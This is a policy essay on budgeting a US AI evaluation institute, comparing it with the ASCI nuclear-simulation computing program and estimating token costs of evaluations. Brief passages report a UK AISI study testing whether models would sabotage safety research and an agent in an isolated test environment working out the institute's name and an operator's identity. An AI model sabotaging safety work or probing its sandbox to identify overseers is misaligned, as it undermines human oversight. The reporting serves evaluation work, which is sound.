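IFP has estimated what the American center would need to carry out the tasks in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. In the "limited" version, the center would spend $26 million a year to run basic evaluations, write baseline standards and give officials a clearer view of the main risks. The full version costs $84 million. Of that, $24.6 million would go to developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million to running evaluations and monitoring the field, $10.2 million to sharing the findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bringing AI experts into government. The rest would cover leadership, support staff, contracts, computing and overhead.

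For its estimates, IFP takes the $195,200 salary as the average and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and the agency's internal costs, which gives about $350,000 a person. It adds 10 percent for other overhead, then 10 percent of that subtotal for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. Each dollar spent on staff therefore requires a total budget of about $1.30 (1.10 × 1.18). Dividing $26 million by 1.30 leaves $20 million for staff, enough for 57 people. The same arithmetic gives the other columns of this table.

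| Budget line | $10 million (current allocation) | $26 million (limited) | $84 million (full) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, at $350,000 each | $7.7 million | $20.0 million | $64.7 million |
| Other overhead | $0.8 million | $2.0 million | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | $0.8 million | $2.2 million | $7.1 million |
| Computing | $0.7 million | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |
| **People employed** | **22** | **57** | **185** |

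About 77 percent of the money goes to staff, close to ASCI's share. IFP allows one support post for every six to ten technical posts, so a staff of 57 would include about 50 evaluators and researchers. Split evenly among cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign models, safeguards and standards, they would form teams of about ten. That is enough to test a few models a year thoroughly, but two resignations from the same team would be a serious loss.

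The hardest part of recruitment is competing with AI companies for the most highly paid staff, which an average salary does not show. According to the Federation of American Scientists, people who join AI companies straight from a PhD often earn twice the federal cap, and senior researchers five times or more. If the institute matched this for its 50 technical staff, with 40 at twice the cap and 10 at five times, each group would add $7.8 million to the salary bill. The total increase of $15.6 million would raise the budget from $26 million to about $42 million without adding any staff. Since UK AISI recruits well at much less than company pay, the institute would not have to match it for everyone. It could sensibly pay far more to the few people who have led the training of large models and rely on the appeal of the work to attract the rest.

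IFP seems too optimistic in assuming that an evaluation can run for many years without a major update, leaving the staff who built it free to move to other work. Models soon outgrow the tests, so the institute would have to keep most of its developers building new ones, which makes $26 million a minimum even for the limited version.

### Which legal form

The quickest way to add staff is to hire private evaluators by contract. They already have experienced people and can pay what they like. IFP thinks that companies and outside groups can do much of the research, and that industry is already good at measuring general ability. But a contractor that also tests models for the companies has a reason to keep them happy, and its staff take what they learn with them when the contract ends. The government also needs people who can tell good work from bad before it pays. Contracts are better suited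 to defined tasks, such as building a simulated network or running an uplift study, than to judging whether a model is dangerous.

An existing weapons laboratory would bring security clearances, secure buildings and decades of experience in giving officials unwelcome technical advice. NNSA already leads the testing of models for nuclear risk, and IFP expects the Energy Department to help build the tests that need expertise in biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The laboratories are less suited to other subjects. The Federation of American Scientists observes that their AI work is mostly about using AI for scientific discovery, and consumer products and international standards fall well outside their mission. AI evaluation would also have to compete with the stockpile for attention. It makes sense to give the laboratories the classified weapons questions and leave the rest to other organizations.

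CAISI could also grow as a civil-service office. It already has agreements with the companies, and the British example shows that a government department can run a capable evaluator if it has the money. But federal hiring is slow, only special categories of post can exceed the pay cap, and the office is exposed to politics, as the dismissal in April showed. A bill called the EPIC Act would help a little by creating a nonprofit foundation to raise private money for NIST, which could fund fellowships, for example. That might bring in recruits, but if AI companies were among the donors, they would be partly funding the office that evaluates them.

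The Federation of American Scientists prefers a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department, called the National AI Laboratory. The federation argues that many senior researchers feel confined by company secrecy and that some have taken large pay cuts to move to universities. A laboratory that let them publish and work on important problems could attract people who would never join the civil service. The proposal describes a prototype with dozens of researchers for a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and a full laboratory, which it compares to the Software Engineering Institute, a defense FFRDC with about 700 staff and $130 million a year.

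The Software Engineering Institute's budget undercuts the promise of competitive pay. The institute spends about $186,000 per employee on everything, including buildings and computers, whereas IFP's full version of CAISI would spend $454,000. At IFP's rate, 700 people would cost nearly $320 million a year. An FFRDC may pay more than the civil service, but it still needs reasonably steady funding from Congress. The Commerce Department sponsors only one FFRDC, for cybersecurity, and it is among the smallest in the country.

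Setting up an FFRDC also takes time. The department would have to show that no existing source can meet the need, publish at least three notices over 90 days, pass a White House review and choose a contractor. Recent FFRDCs took 12 to 18 months from the first notice, and the cybersecurity center took 17. Several generations of AI models would come out in that time. The rules also require the sponsor to have enough expertise of its own to judge the laboratory's work. The Federation of American Scientists expects the center at NIST to provide it, but that center has money for about 22 people and no permanent director, so it would struggle to supervise a laboratory several times its size.

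The FFRDC therefore cannot replace a strong government office. Raising CAISSI to the $26 million level would come first, because every other arrangement needs that office. The smaller prototype could follow while the office grows. It would also test the Federation's main claim, that freedom to publish can make up for salaries well below the companies', before Congress commits to a laboratory of several hundred people.

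## Buying computers at the frontier: the weapons program and its suppliers

Computers took only about 15 percent of ASCI's budget, but the rest of the program depended on them. In 1994 nobody sold machines as fast as the weapons laboratories wanted, so the government had to get private companies to develop them. It did this as a customer, and for about ten years it strongly influenced what the companies built. Governments might hope to get AI companies to cooperate in the same way, by buying from them.

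### The 100-teraflop requirement

Engineers measure a supercomputer's speed by the number of arithmetic operations it performs each second on numbers with many digits. A billion operations a second is one gigaflops, and a trillion is one teraflops. In 1994, Randy Christensen and Charlie McMillan of Livermore estimated how much speed stockpile stewardship would require, in a short note that Larzelere reprints. They began with boost, the moment when fusing hydrogen gas strengthens the explosion in a weapon's first stage. Simulating it in two dimensions took 500 hours on a Cray Y-MP, a supercomputer of the time. The note then scales this up:

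- Three dimensions instead of two would take 1,000 times as long, or 500,000 hours.
- The existing programs contained correction factors fitted to past nuclear tests. As the weapons aged, better physics would have to replace these factors, which would take another 100 times as long, or 50 million hours.
- An analyst needs the answer within about 100 hours, or four days, to remember what the calculation was for and have time to try again. Doing 50 million hours of work in 100 hours takes 500,000 Crays.
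- Each Cray could perform at most 333 million operations a second, so the total comes to about 167 teraflops.

Los Alamos and Sandia independently confirmed the estimate, and ASCI set its goal at 100 teraflops after allowing for more efficient programs. Christensen and McMillan expected that at this speed, errors from how the computer solved the equations would become too small to matter, so a strange result would point to a gap in the physics.

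The estimate was rough. Both multipliers are round numbers, and if better physics had required 1,000 times as much computing instead of 100, the answer would have been 1,670 teraflops. The note acknowledges that further research would raise the figure in some ways and lower it in others, and adds, "Hopefully they will balance each other out." But each step is explicit, so a skeptical official could see which assumption to question.

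Livermore's fastest machine at the time ran at 13.7 gigaflops, or 13.7 billion operations a second (Larzelere's summary misprints this as million). Reaching 100 teraflops in ten years meant a 7,300-fold increase, or one doubling about every nine months. Under Moore's Law, the usual rule for progress in computer chips, performance doubled about every 18 months at constant cost, which gives a 100-fold increase in ten years. ASCI therefore needed about 70 times the speed it would get by waiting and spending the same amount. It could make up part of the difference by buying much bigger machines, if someone could make them work.

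The Energy Department's first budget estimate, in 1995, assumed a 1,000-fold increase in computing capability, according to GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999). After Clinton endorsed the test ban that August, the department raised the goal to 100,000-fold. It expected a tenfold gain from better software and the rest from hardware.

### An industry short of customers

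Nine computer companies presented papers at the Santa Fe workshop in September 1994. By the following March, nearly all of them had gone out of business, were in financial trouble or earned most of their revenue from other products. They had designed their largest machines for the government, their best-paying customer, and commercial users had little interest in those machines. After the Cold War ended and the government set out to reduce its deficit, there were too few orders to support all the companies competing for them. Even Cray Research, which had supplied most of the weapons laboratories' supercomputers in the 1980s, ran into financial trouble, and Silicon Graphics (SGI) bought it in February 1996.

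The personal computer had drawn many companies away from supercomputers, but it also made a cheaper kind of supercomputer possible. Manufacturers sold millions of desktop machines, which spread the cost of designing a processor over a huge market. A supercomputer could link thousands of these processors and divide a problem among them. ASCI had little choice but to adopt this approach, called parallel processing, because the older designs were nearing their limits.

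Many experts doubted that parallel computing would work on such a scale. Programmers would have to split a simulation into thousands of pieces that constantly exchanged data, and processors would sit idle while they waited for it. With so many parts, some would always be failing. Several early makers of parallel computers had already gone bankrupt, partly because customers did not want to rewrite their software.

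ASCI's leaders decided that a healthy industry was in their own interest. They let a company design a system as large as it believed it could sell to others, then paid it to build a much larger version. This kept the government from again becoming the only buyer, but the laboratories had to adapt their programs to designs made partly for other customers.

### ASCI Red and the two Blues

Gil Weigand, ASCI's first director, announced the first purchase on January 5, 1995, before the program had a budget. The machine would go to Sandia, which had experience with parallel computers, and would be the first to reach one teraflops. The computing directors of Los Alamos and Livermore had expected to get the first machine and were shocked. The Energy Department started the purchase with $15 million from a fund for transferring laboratory technology to industry. Companies had 30 days to submit proposals,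 and Intel won the contract.

ASCI Red used more than 9,000 Intel processors of the kind then found in desktop computers. It passed one teraflops at Intel's plant on December 4, 1996. One university computer scientist had predicted that nobody would reach that speed until 1999. The contract required Intel to keep delivering hardware until the machine met its specifications. But within a year of delivering the machine, Intel stopped making supercomputers because it realized it was competing with the companies that bought its processors.

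For the next purchase, Los Alamos and Livermore chose a different design, in which each group of processors shares one memory and a network connects the groups. They thought Red's design worked but doubted that enough other customers would buy it. The budget covered one machine, ASCI Blue, but when the proposals came in, Reis and Weigand decided to buy two, Blue Mountain from SGI for Los Alamos and Blue Pacific from IBM for Livermore. Networks were not yet secure enough for weapons scientists at one laboratory to work productively on a computer at another, and a second supplier was insurance in case the first failed. The two together cost almost $220 million, according to GAO.

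The insurance proved useful. Most Livermore staff had wanted the SGI machine, which was technically more interesting, but David Cooper, the new head of computing, argued for IBM's solid engineering. Blue Mountain later failed often when Los Alamos tried to run it as a single system, and did not pass all its acceptance tests on time. Blue Pacific had problems too. A simulation running on 1,000 processors had to save its results in 1,000 separate files.

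Larzelere's appendix lists the final configurations of the main machines. Peak speed is the theoretical maximum if every processor is always busy. Linpack is a standard test in which the computer solves a large set of equations. Its results determine the order of the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers.

| Machine | Supplier | Laboratory | Installed | Peak speed (teraflops) | Linpack speed (teraflops) |
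|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (after a 1999 upgrade) | Intel | Sandia | 1997 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Blue Mountain | SGI | Los Alamos | 1998 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Blue Pacific | IBM | Livermore | 1999 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| White | IBM | Livermore | 2000 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| Q | Compaq, later Hewlett-Packard | Los Alamos | 2002 | 20.5 | 13.9 |
| Purple | IBM | Livermore | 2005 | 92.8 | 75.8 |
| BlueGene/L | IBM | Livermore | 2005 | 367.0 | 280.6 |

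The program stayed close to its schedule but did not always meet it. In 1999, GAO recorded plans for a 10-teraflop machine in fiscal year 2000 and a 30-teraflop machine in 2001. Livermore accepted the first, White, in September 2000, and it was faster than planned. Los Alamos got the second, Q, a year late and at two-thirds of the planned speed. ASCI wanted 100 teraflops by the end of 2004, but Purple, the machine meant to reach that target, arrived in the summer of 2005 with a peak speed slightly below it. BlueGene/L, which was not in the original plan, easily passed the target.

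### PathForward and the partnership with IBM

In late 1997, a team from the laboratories and the Energy Department compared the industry's plans with ASCI's needs and listed the technologies that would not be ready in time. Besides buying complete machines, the program then paid companies to develop these technologies under a set of contracts called PathForward. One of the first contracts was for faster networks between processors, because a slow network could leave a whole machine waiting for data. Others paid for Lustre, a system for storing files across many disks, and for moving software tools to the free operating system Linux.

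These components were modest compared with a complete supercomputer, but they spread much further. The Advanced Simulation and Computing Program describes Lustre as the most commonly used file system among major computer centers. It also says it provided the initial funding for using InfiniBand in supercomputers, where it is now the most common type of network. An industry group had created the InfiniBand standard, so the program only helped adapt it. The companies could sell both technologies to other customers, as ASCI's leaders had intended.

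PathForward also gave the laboratories a cheaper alternative to the largest machines. In 2002, Livermore used money from outside ASCI to order a cluster of 1,152 computers, each with two Intel processors. PathForward had helped to fund the cluster's network and file system. The cluster became the fifth most powerful computer in the world. Larzelere guesses that such clusters cost tens of millions of dollars, compared with the low hundreds of millions for ASCI's largest machines. The clusters handled many small jobs well, but they moved data more slowly than the largest machines, which limited their use for the biggest weapons simulations.

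IBM became ASCI's most important supplier, though its participation was uncertain at first. It had only just begun to sell parallel computers, and demand was weak. In 1995, Reis and Weigand visited its chief executive, Lou Gerstner, to explain why the end of nuclear testing made the computers necessary, and he promised IBM's support. In November 1994, Livermore's fastest computer had ranked 41st in the world and IBM's best machine 54th. By late 2000, ASCI White, which IBM built for Livermore, was the fastest computer in the world.

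The contracts had to cover machines that would take three or four years to build from parts that did not yet exist. Livermore and IBM agreed that if IBM could not deliver something on time, they would renegotiate the specifications and, if necessary, the price. The contract for Purple also let either side withdraw without heavy penalties if those talks failed. IBM delivered smaller early versions so that programmers could prepare their software. A Livermore engineer who had worked with IBM's developers at their plant in Poughkeepsie, New York, recalled that knowing them personally helped solve later problems faster.

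The specifications left room for changes, but they set a target speed and, in proportion to processor speed, minimums or ranges for memory, disk storage and the rate at which data moved through the machine. A company therefore could not meet them just by adding processors that would sit idle most of the time. An official buying AI tests could likewise specify several kinds of performance, so that a contractor could not meet the target by improving a single score.

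### Purple and BlueGene/L

As the machines grew, their demand for electricity and floor space became a problem. Red had used 1.6 megawatts, and Q needed 2.5 megawatts and almost ten times the floor space. In 2000, David Nowak and Mark Seager of Livermore visited an IBM research center to look at network technology. There they heard about a computer that IBM was designing for particle physics, with huge numbers of small, slow, efficient processors. Seager decided that ASCI would want the entire computer.

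The other laboratories doubted that anyone could program the machine, because nobody had used more than a few thousand processors at once. The program asked a panel of computer scientists from universities, other agencies and other national laboratories to review the idea in early 2001. The panel strongly supported further research but advised the program to aim for working applications rather than the earliest possible delivery. IBM and Livermore signed a research contract that November, with no commitment to buy a full machine.

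IBM later offered a full-scale BlueGene/L as an option in its bid for Purple. Budget cuts made it uncertain whether the program could afford both machines. Seager, who led the negotiations, used Livermore's success with its cheap cluster to push the price down. The laboratory saved more by leaving out IBM's job-scheduling software. In November 2002, the energy secretary announced a $290 million contract for the two. They ran real simulations almost as soon as IBM installed them in 2005.

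The price per teraflops of peak speed fell from about $32 million for the two Blues to about $0.6 million for Purple and BlueGene/L combined. That is a 50-fold improvement in less than seven years, when Moore's Law would have given about 20-fold. BlueGene/L accounts for most of the difference, but it was less suitable than Purple for some weapons programs. Livermore could easily move those programs to Purple from the earlier IBM machines.

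### What the auditors criticized

GAO's reviews were less favorable. In July 1998, GAO reported that the Energy Department kept scientific computers out of its normal process for reviewing purchases and left their review to the offices that wanted them. GAO said all computers should go through that process. The department replied that its own reviews met the intent of the 1996 law on federal technology purchases.

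The 1999 audit of ASCI itself found that the program had not updated its strategic plan since 1996, and that in its first three years it had prepared annual plans irregularly or not at all. It had hundreds of milestones, but most had no defined criteria for success. One, called "micro-aging", was due in 1997. Officials at Los Alamos had not heard of it and thought it was Sandia's responsibility. Sandia officials agreed that it was theirs and said they had met it, but could not say precisely what it had required.

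Costs were also hard to follow. The estimate for fiscal years 1996 to 2001 had grown from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion. The department attributed much of the increase to the more ambitious computing goal, but acknowledged that such unusual technology was hard to price. It tracked only each laboratory's total spending, so it could not tell which projects were over budget. At Sandia, half the software projects were late in March 1999. The laboratory did not mention in its list of accomplishments for 1998 that one of the most important was six months behind.

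The department announced that Blue Mountain had set a world record for sustained speed, but did not say that the test was much easier than the one in the contract. On the contract's test, the machine would have reached half the announced speed. AI developers can similarly make their systems look better than they are by choosing which test scores to publish.

GAO recommended a system for planning and tracking progress, cost tracking for each project, and oversight at the highest level of the department. The department accepted the first recommendation and promised a new program plan and quarterly progress reports. It rejected the other two. It said it already had senior oversight and adequate financial systems, and needed flexibility to respond to changes in the computer industry. GAO agreed that some flexibility was necessary but did not think the need for it excused weak cost control in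 a $5 billion program.

The decision to buy BlueGene/L shows the value of flexibility, since a rigid plan made in 1996 could not have included it. But hardware was the easiest part of the program to check, because checking it only required confirming that a machine had arrived and passed its tests. Software and supporting technology took $3.9 billion of the estimated $5.2 billion, and GAO found their milestones too vague to judge. It could find only one software milestone with technical criteria, a prototype three-dimensional simulation of a weapon's first stage, due by the end of 1999. Livermore completed it that December. This is only one case, but it suggests that precise criteria did not hinder the research.

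### Commodity parts and a smaller share of the market

Buying ordinary processors made the government's machines affordable but also tied them to what other customers wanted. Japan showed an alternative in 2002 with the Earth Simulator, a computer with custom processors for climate and earthquake research. It reached about 90 percent of its peak speed on the Linpack benchmark, compared with 60 percent for White and about half for Blue Mountain. But it reportedly cost $350 million and used 10 megawatts. BlueGene/L, then only a quarter of its final size, overtook it in 2004.

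The National Research Council found in *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) that clusters of commodity parts served many scientists well, but that some important government work needed custom machines that could move data faster. Private demand for such machines was too small to keep their makers in business. The report therefore urged the agencies that relied on supercomputers to plan together and ensure that the country had more than one strong supplier. BlueGene/L partly answers the criticism of commodity clusters, because IBM connected its modest processors with a custom network. It also supports the report's main argument, since it would probably not have been built at that scale without a government buyer.

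The Energy Department did begin to buy jointly through an arrangement called CORAL, in which Livermore and two of the department's civilian laboratories, Oak Ridge and Argonne, ordered their next machines together. In 2014 the department announced $325 million for two of these machines from IBM, Summit for Oak Ridge and Sierra for Livermore. Both used graphics processors, chips originally developed for video games, and in 2018 they took the top rankings for the United States. The department also revived the PathForward name in 2017 for a $258 million round of contracts with six companies, which had to pay at least 40 percent of the total cost.

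A second round of CORAL produced El Capitan, Livermore's current flagship. The department signed a $600 million contract with Cray in 2019, shortly before Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought the company. The weapons program had expected the machine in 2023. El Capitan entered the Top500 in first place in November 2024, with a Linpack speed of 1.7 million teraflops, and still held that place a year later.

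The weapons laboratories have less say over the chips inside their supercomputers. A 2023 National Academies report for NNSA on computing after El Capitan, *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape*, warned that large cloud-computing companies now dominate demand for advanced hardware and that the government's influence over manufacturers is shrinking. The cloud companies also design some of their own chips and compete with the laboratories for staff. AI programs can use less precise arithmetic than weapons simulations need, so manufacturers have reason to devote less of each chip to high-precision arithmetic. The report concluded that NNSA could not continue as before and should consider other ways of acquiring computers, including closer work with the cloud companies and more specialized hardware.

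The Top500 is a poor measure of this loss of influence. It omits many of the largest private machines, because companies that build them for AI have little reason to run Linpack and submit the result. A government laboratory can therefore stay in first place while its share of the market falls.

### France buys its supplier

France carried out its last nuclear test in January 1996 and also turned to simulation. Its atomic energy commission, the CEA, designs the country's warheads and bought a series of supercomputers for the work. Compaq supplied the first large one, called Tera, in 2001. The CEA developed later machines with the French company Bull. This gave France a domestic supplier, but the country could not spread its orders among several as the United States did.

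Atos, a French technology services company, bought Bull in 2014. Ten years later Atos was in severe financial trouble, and the French government feared that the supplier of its weapons computers might fail or come under foreign ownership. In July 2025, the government signed an agreement to buy Atos's advanced computing business for up to €410 million, and Atos expected to complete the sale in 2026.

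The business cost less than El Capitan alone. Buying it may be reasonable for a government that depends on one supplier, but the business still has to sell computers to other customers, or the state will have to cover the cost of developing each new generation. The purchase secures the skill of designing and assembling the machines the weapons program needs, although France still depends on foreign companies for the most advanced processors.

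### Buying power over AI companies

Besides getting fast delivery from their suppliers, the weapons laboratories influenced designs early, saw technical plans long before the public did, and followed IBM's progress week by week. An AI evaluator would value this kind of inside knowledge at least as much as a lower price.

IBM had reasons to agree beyond the $290 million contract, which was tiny compared with its annual revenue of around $80 billion. Nick Donofrio, an IBM executive, said that the company wanted to serve the country and that the difficulty of the work attracted its researchers. But the government also had influence because it was the leading customer for the largest machines, and success with those helped IBM sell smaller ones.

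No government is in that position with the leading AI companies, which earn most of their revenue from businesses and consumers. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each charge the government $1 for a year's use of their AI assistants. The companies clearly wanted the government as a user but did not need its money. An agency that pays $1 has little revenue to withhold, although a company hoping for larger contracts may still want to please it.

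A government agency could refuse to buy any AI model that had not passed an independent test, which might matter to a company that wants defense or intelligence work. The company could still release an untested model to everyone else, or give up government sales if the conditions became too costly. Smaller countries would have even less business to offer unless they bought together, as the American laboratories did under CORAL.

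France's solution of buying the supplier is far less realistic for frontier AI. At its May 2026 valuation, Anthropic was worth roughly 2,000 times what France agreed to pay for its supercomputer maker. A government could take a small stake, but it would not gain control, and it would have a financial interest in the company it was supposed to judge.

PathForward is a more promising precedent because it did not require the government to outspend the market. It paid for specific components that companies would not have developed in time on their own. An AI institute could do the same for tools that mainly benefit evaluators, such as a way for outsiders to test a model's inner workings without being able to copy its weights. Companies might accept such a tool more readily if they had helped design it and could use it for their own testing. The American center's small budget leaves little room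 for this after salaries, but testing software should cost far less than the hardware PathForward paid for.

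## Deciding how much computing power an AI evaluator needs

Christensen and McMillan estimated ASCI's needs by starting from one weapons simulation and multiplying. An AI evaluator can do the same, starting from one attempt at one test. A weapons simulation needed a single enormous machine because all its parts had to exchange data constantly, but an AI evaluation consists of thousands of separate attempts, which can run on different computers at different times. For most of its work, an evaluator therefore needs money for computing more than it needs a supercomputer.

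### Six uses of computing power

This table gives rough estimates of scale, counted where possible in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run and train most AI models.

| Use | Approximate scale | Does it need a public machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Running a company's model through the company's own interface | Thousands to millions of dollars in fees | No, the developer's computers run the model |
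| Running an open-weight model | About 16 GPUs for a very large model | No, rented GPUs are enough |
| Fine-tuning (retraining a model) for elicitation | 16 to 200 GPUs for days or weeks | No, but a reserved share of one helps |
| Interpretability research | One GPU to several hundred | Sometimes, for the largest projects |
| Testing in classified facilities | A few dozen GPUs | Yes, or a cloud service cleared for secrets |
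| Training a frontier model | Tens of thousands of GPUs for months | Yes, if a government wants its own model |

Much of the institutes' published work falls in the first row. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four company models would sabotage safety research. One of the four, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, also helped run the tests by playing the human users and making up the output of the software tools. A public supercomputer could have run these models only if their developers had handed over the weights.

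The evaluator needs ordinary servers to run the tasks, and it has to secure them. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator.

To run an open-weight model, an evaluator needs at least enough chips to hold it in memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs 13 of them, or in practice two servers with eight each. Retraining all the weights takes about 16 bytes per weight in a common setup, because the computer also has to track how each one is changing. That comes to 16,000 gigabytes, or 200 H100s. Other methods need less memory because they train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged.

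Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal calculations, so it needs the weights too. Classified tests need a secure building more than many chips, and someone has to install the model there. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The Department of Energy leads the testing for nuclear risk and coordinates the government's assessments of chemical and biological threats, so its laboratories are a natural place for classified tests.

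Training a frontier model requires far more computing power. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, has 5,444 of these chips, according to the government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025). At that rate, Isambard-AI would need about 530 days with no other users to reach the threshold.

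### A worked budget

Suppose an evaluator's test suite has 500 tasks, a model gets ten attempts at each, and each attempt uses 2 million tokens. Companies charge by the token, which is a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. The suite uses 500 × 10 × 2 million, or 10 billion tokens, which cost $100,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. Running ten such suites on twelve models would cost $12 million. This is more than CAISSI's yearly allotment of $10 million, and more than 15 times what IFP's formula would set aside for computing out of that allotment.

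Actual prices depend on the kind of token. Developers charge more for output, the text a model writes, than for input, the text it reads. An agent rereads most of the same material at every step, and developers heavily discount input that they have kept in a temporary store called a cache. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the announcement of the company's leading public model, lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input. Anthropic charges 25% more than the input price for new text that it stores in the cache, or $10 per million tokens.

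If 90 percent of the tokens are cached input, 8 percent new input and 2 percent output, a million tokens cost:

0.90 × $0.20 + 0.08 × $10 + 0.02 × $40 = $1.78

OpenAI charges $10 for input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output on GPT-6 Astra. Its prices for GPT-6 Sol are a fifth of those. The same mix of tokens gives these totals.

| Price basis | Per million tokens | One suite | Ten suites on twelve models |
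|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure | $10.00 | $100,000 | $12.0 million |
| Fable 5.2 without caching | $8.64 | $86,400 | $10.4 million |
| Fable 5.2 with caching | $1.78 | $17,800 | $2.1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra with caching | $2.70 | $27,000 | $3.2 million |
| GPT-6 Sol with caching | $0.54 | $5,400 | $0.6 million |

The token mix is an assumption. If output made up 10 percent of the tokens instead of 2, replacing cached input, the Fable price would nearly triple. A government that wants Anthropic to do all the processing in the United States pays another 10 percent. The agent's software also affects the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives an example in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between setups.

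Still, the lower totals look more realistic. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. An attempt that used all 50 million tokens therefore cost less than $1.20 per million, though these were older models.

The imagined suite is also large. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used UK AISI results from 71 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. At the institute's average of $10 per attempt, those 355 attempts would cost about $3,550 per model.

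Evaluators can save more computing power by varying how often they repeat each task. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a statistical method that keeps testing a task while the result is uncertain and stops once it is precise enough. In an evaluation of 200 items with ten attempts each, the method removed 57 to 97 percent of the planned attempts. UK AISI has released a free tool for this, described in *Optimal stopping*. The savings may be smaller in tests for dangerous abilities, because one success in ten attempts can be the most important result and the evaluator has to keep looking for it.

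### Why small budgets understate ability

The limit of 2 million tokens may distort the result more than any error in the price. A discovery from July 2026 illustrates the problem. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack after 60 hours and about $100,000 of use. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to provide the intended security.

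Each attempt in the worked budget costs $20 at the round price. Anthropic spent 5,000 times that on one problem, as much as the whole suite costs in the budget. An evaluator who gave the model the same problem and stopped at $20 would very probably have recorded a failure.

There is little doubt that the attack works. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) acknowledges the weakness, even though some of HAWK's designers work there. According to the cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version that the designers had published as a challenge. The post adds that the attack extends well-known tools and involves no fundamentally new mathematics, so a long search could plausibly have been enough to find it. But this is a single success that a company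 chose to publish, with no comparison to runs that used less computing power, and a researcher occasionally guided the model.

Anthropic's second experiment shows that money is not always enough. The target was a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, cut from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. The model ended its first runs by reporting that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher told the model that it needed to be pushed, and later rejected its proposal to switch to another cipher. After about a billion output tokens, the model had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one of its kind, though still far from practical. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. A budget for deep tests therefore has to include people who can push the model and check what it finds.

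UK AISI has measured the effect of the limit more systematically. It estimates the longest hacking task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the strongest models from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because UK AISI had earlier given the longest task in its suite as 12 hours, but models clearly do better with a higher limit. They solved about 8 percent of the institute's short hacking tasks only when the limit exceeded 10 million tokens, and none completed The Last Ones, a simulated company network, with less than 30 million.

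The institute attributes this to models needing more tokens for tasks that take people longer. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also make better use of a high limit. For models released over the past year, the estimated trend in task length is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so an evaluator with a low limit will underestimate how fast models are improving.

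More computing does not help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues compared the limits that evaluators typically use with much larger ones:

| Test | Typical limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
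| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

How the evaluator divides the tokens also affects scores. On the medical test, ten short attempts scored 0.78, while one long attempt with the same total number of tokens scored 0.50. On FrontierMath, splitting the allowance lowered the scores of three of the newest models. In half of the runs, the model received feedback after each answer on whether it was right, which raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam considerably. A hacker gets similar feedback because an attack visibly works or fails, but someone seeking expert advice often doesn't.

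In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a larger computing budget improved models' scores on hacking tasks but did not meaningfully improve their scores on a set of defensive tasks. If that holds more widely, evaluations with low computing limits understate the threat from attackers more than they understate the help available to defenders.

An evaluator should therefore test at several computing limits, and keep raising them until the score stops improving. The low end shows what an ordinary criminal could do for a few dollars, and the high end shows what a government could do. The expensive results also give early warning of what could soon be done for much less money. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. At the slowest rate, an attack that costs $100,000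 today would cost about $11,000 in a year.

An evaluator does not need to spend $100,000 on every task. The full program of 120 suite runs costs $2.1 million at Fable's cached price. Ten searches as expensive as the $100,000 one on HAWK would add $1 million. The total of about $3 million would be a heavy burden for CAISSI at its present size, but UK AISI could easily afford it.

### Public machines and who may use them

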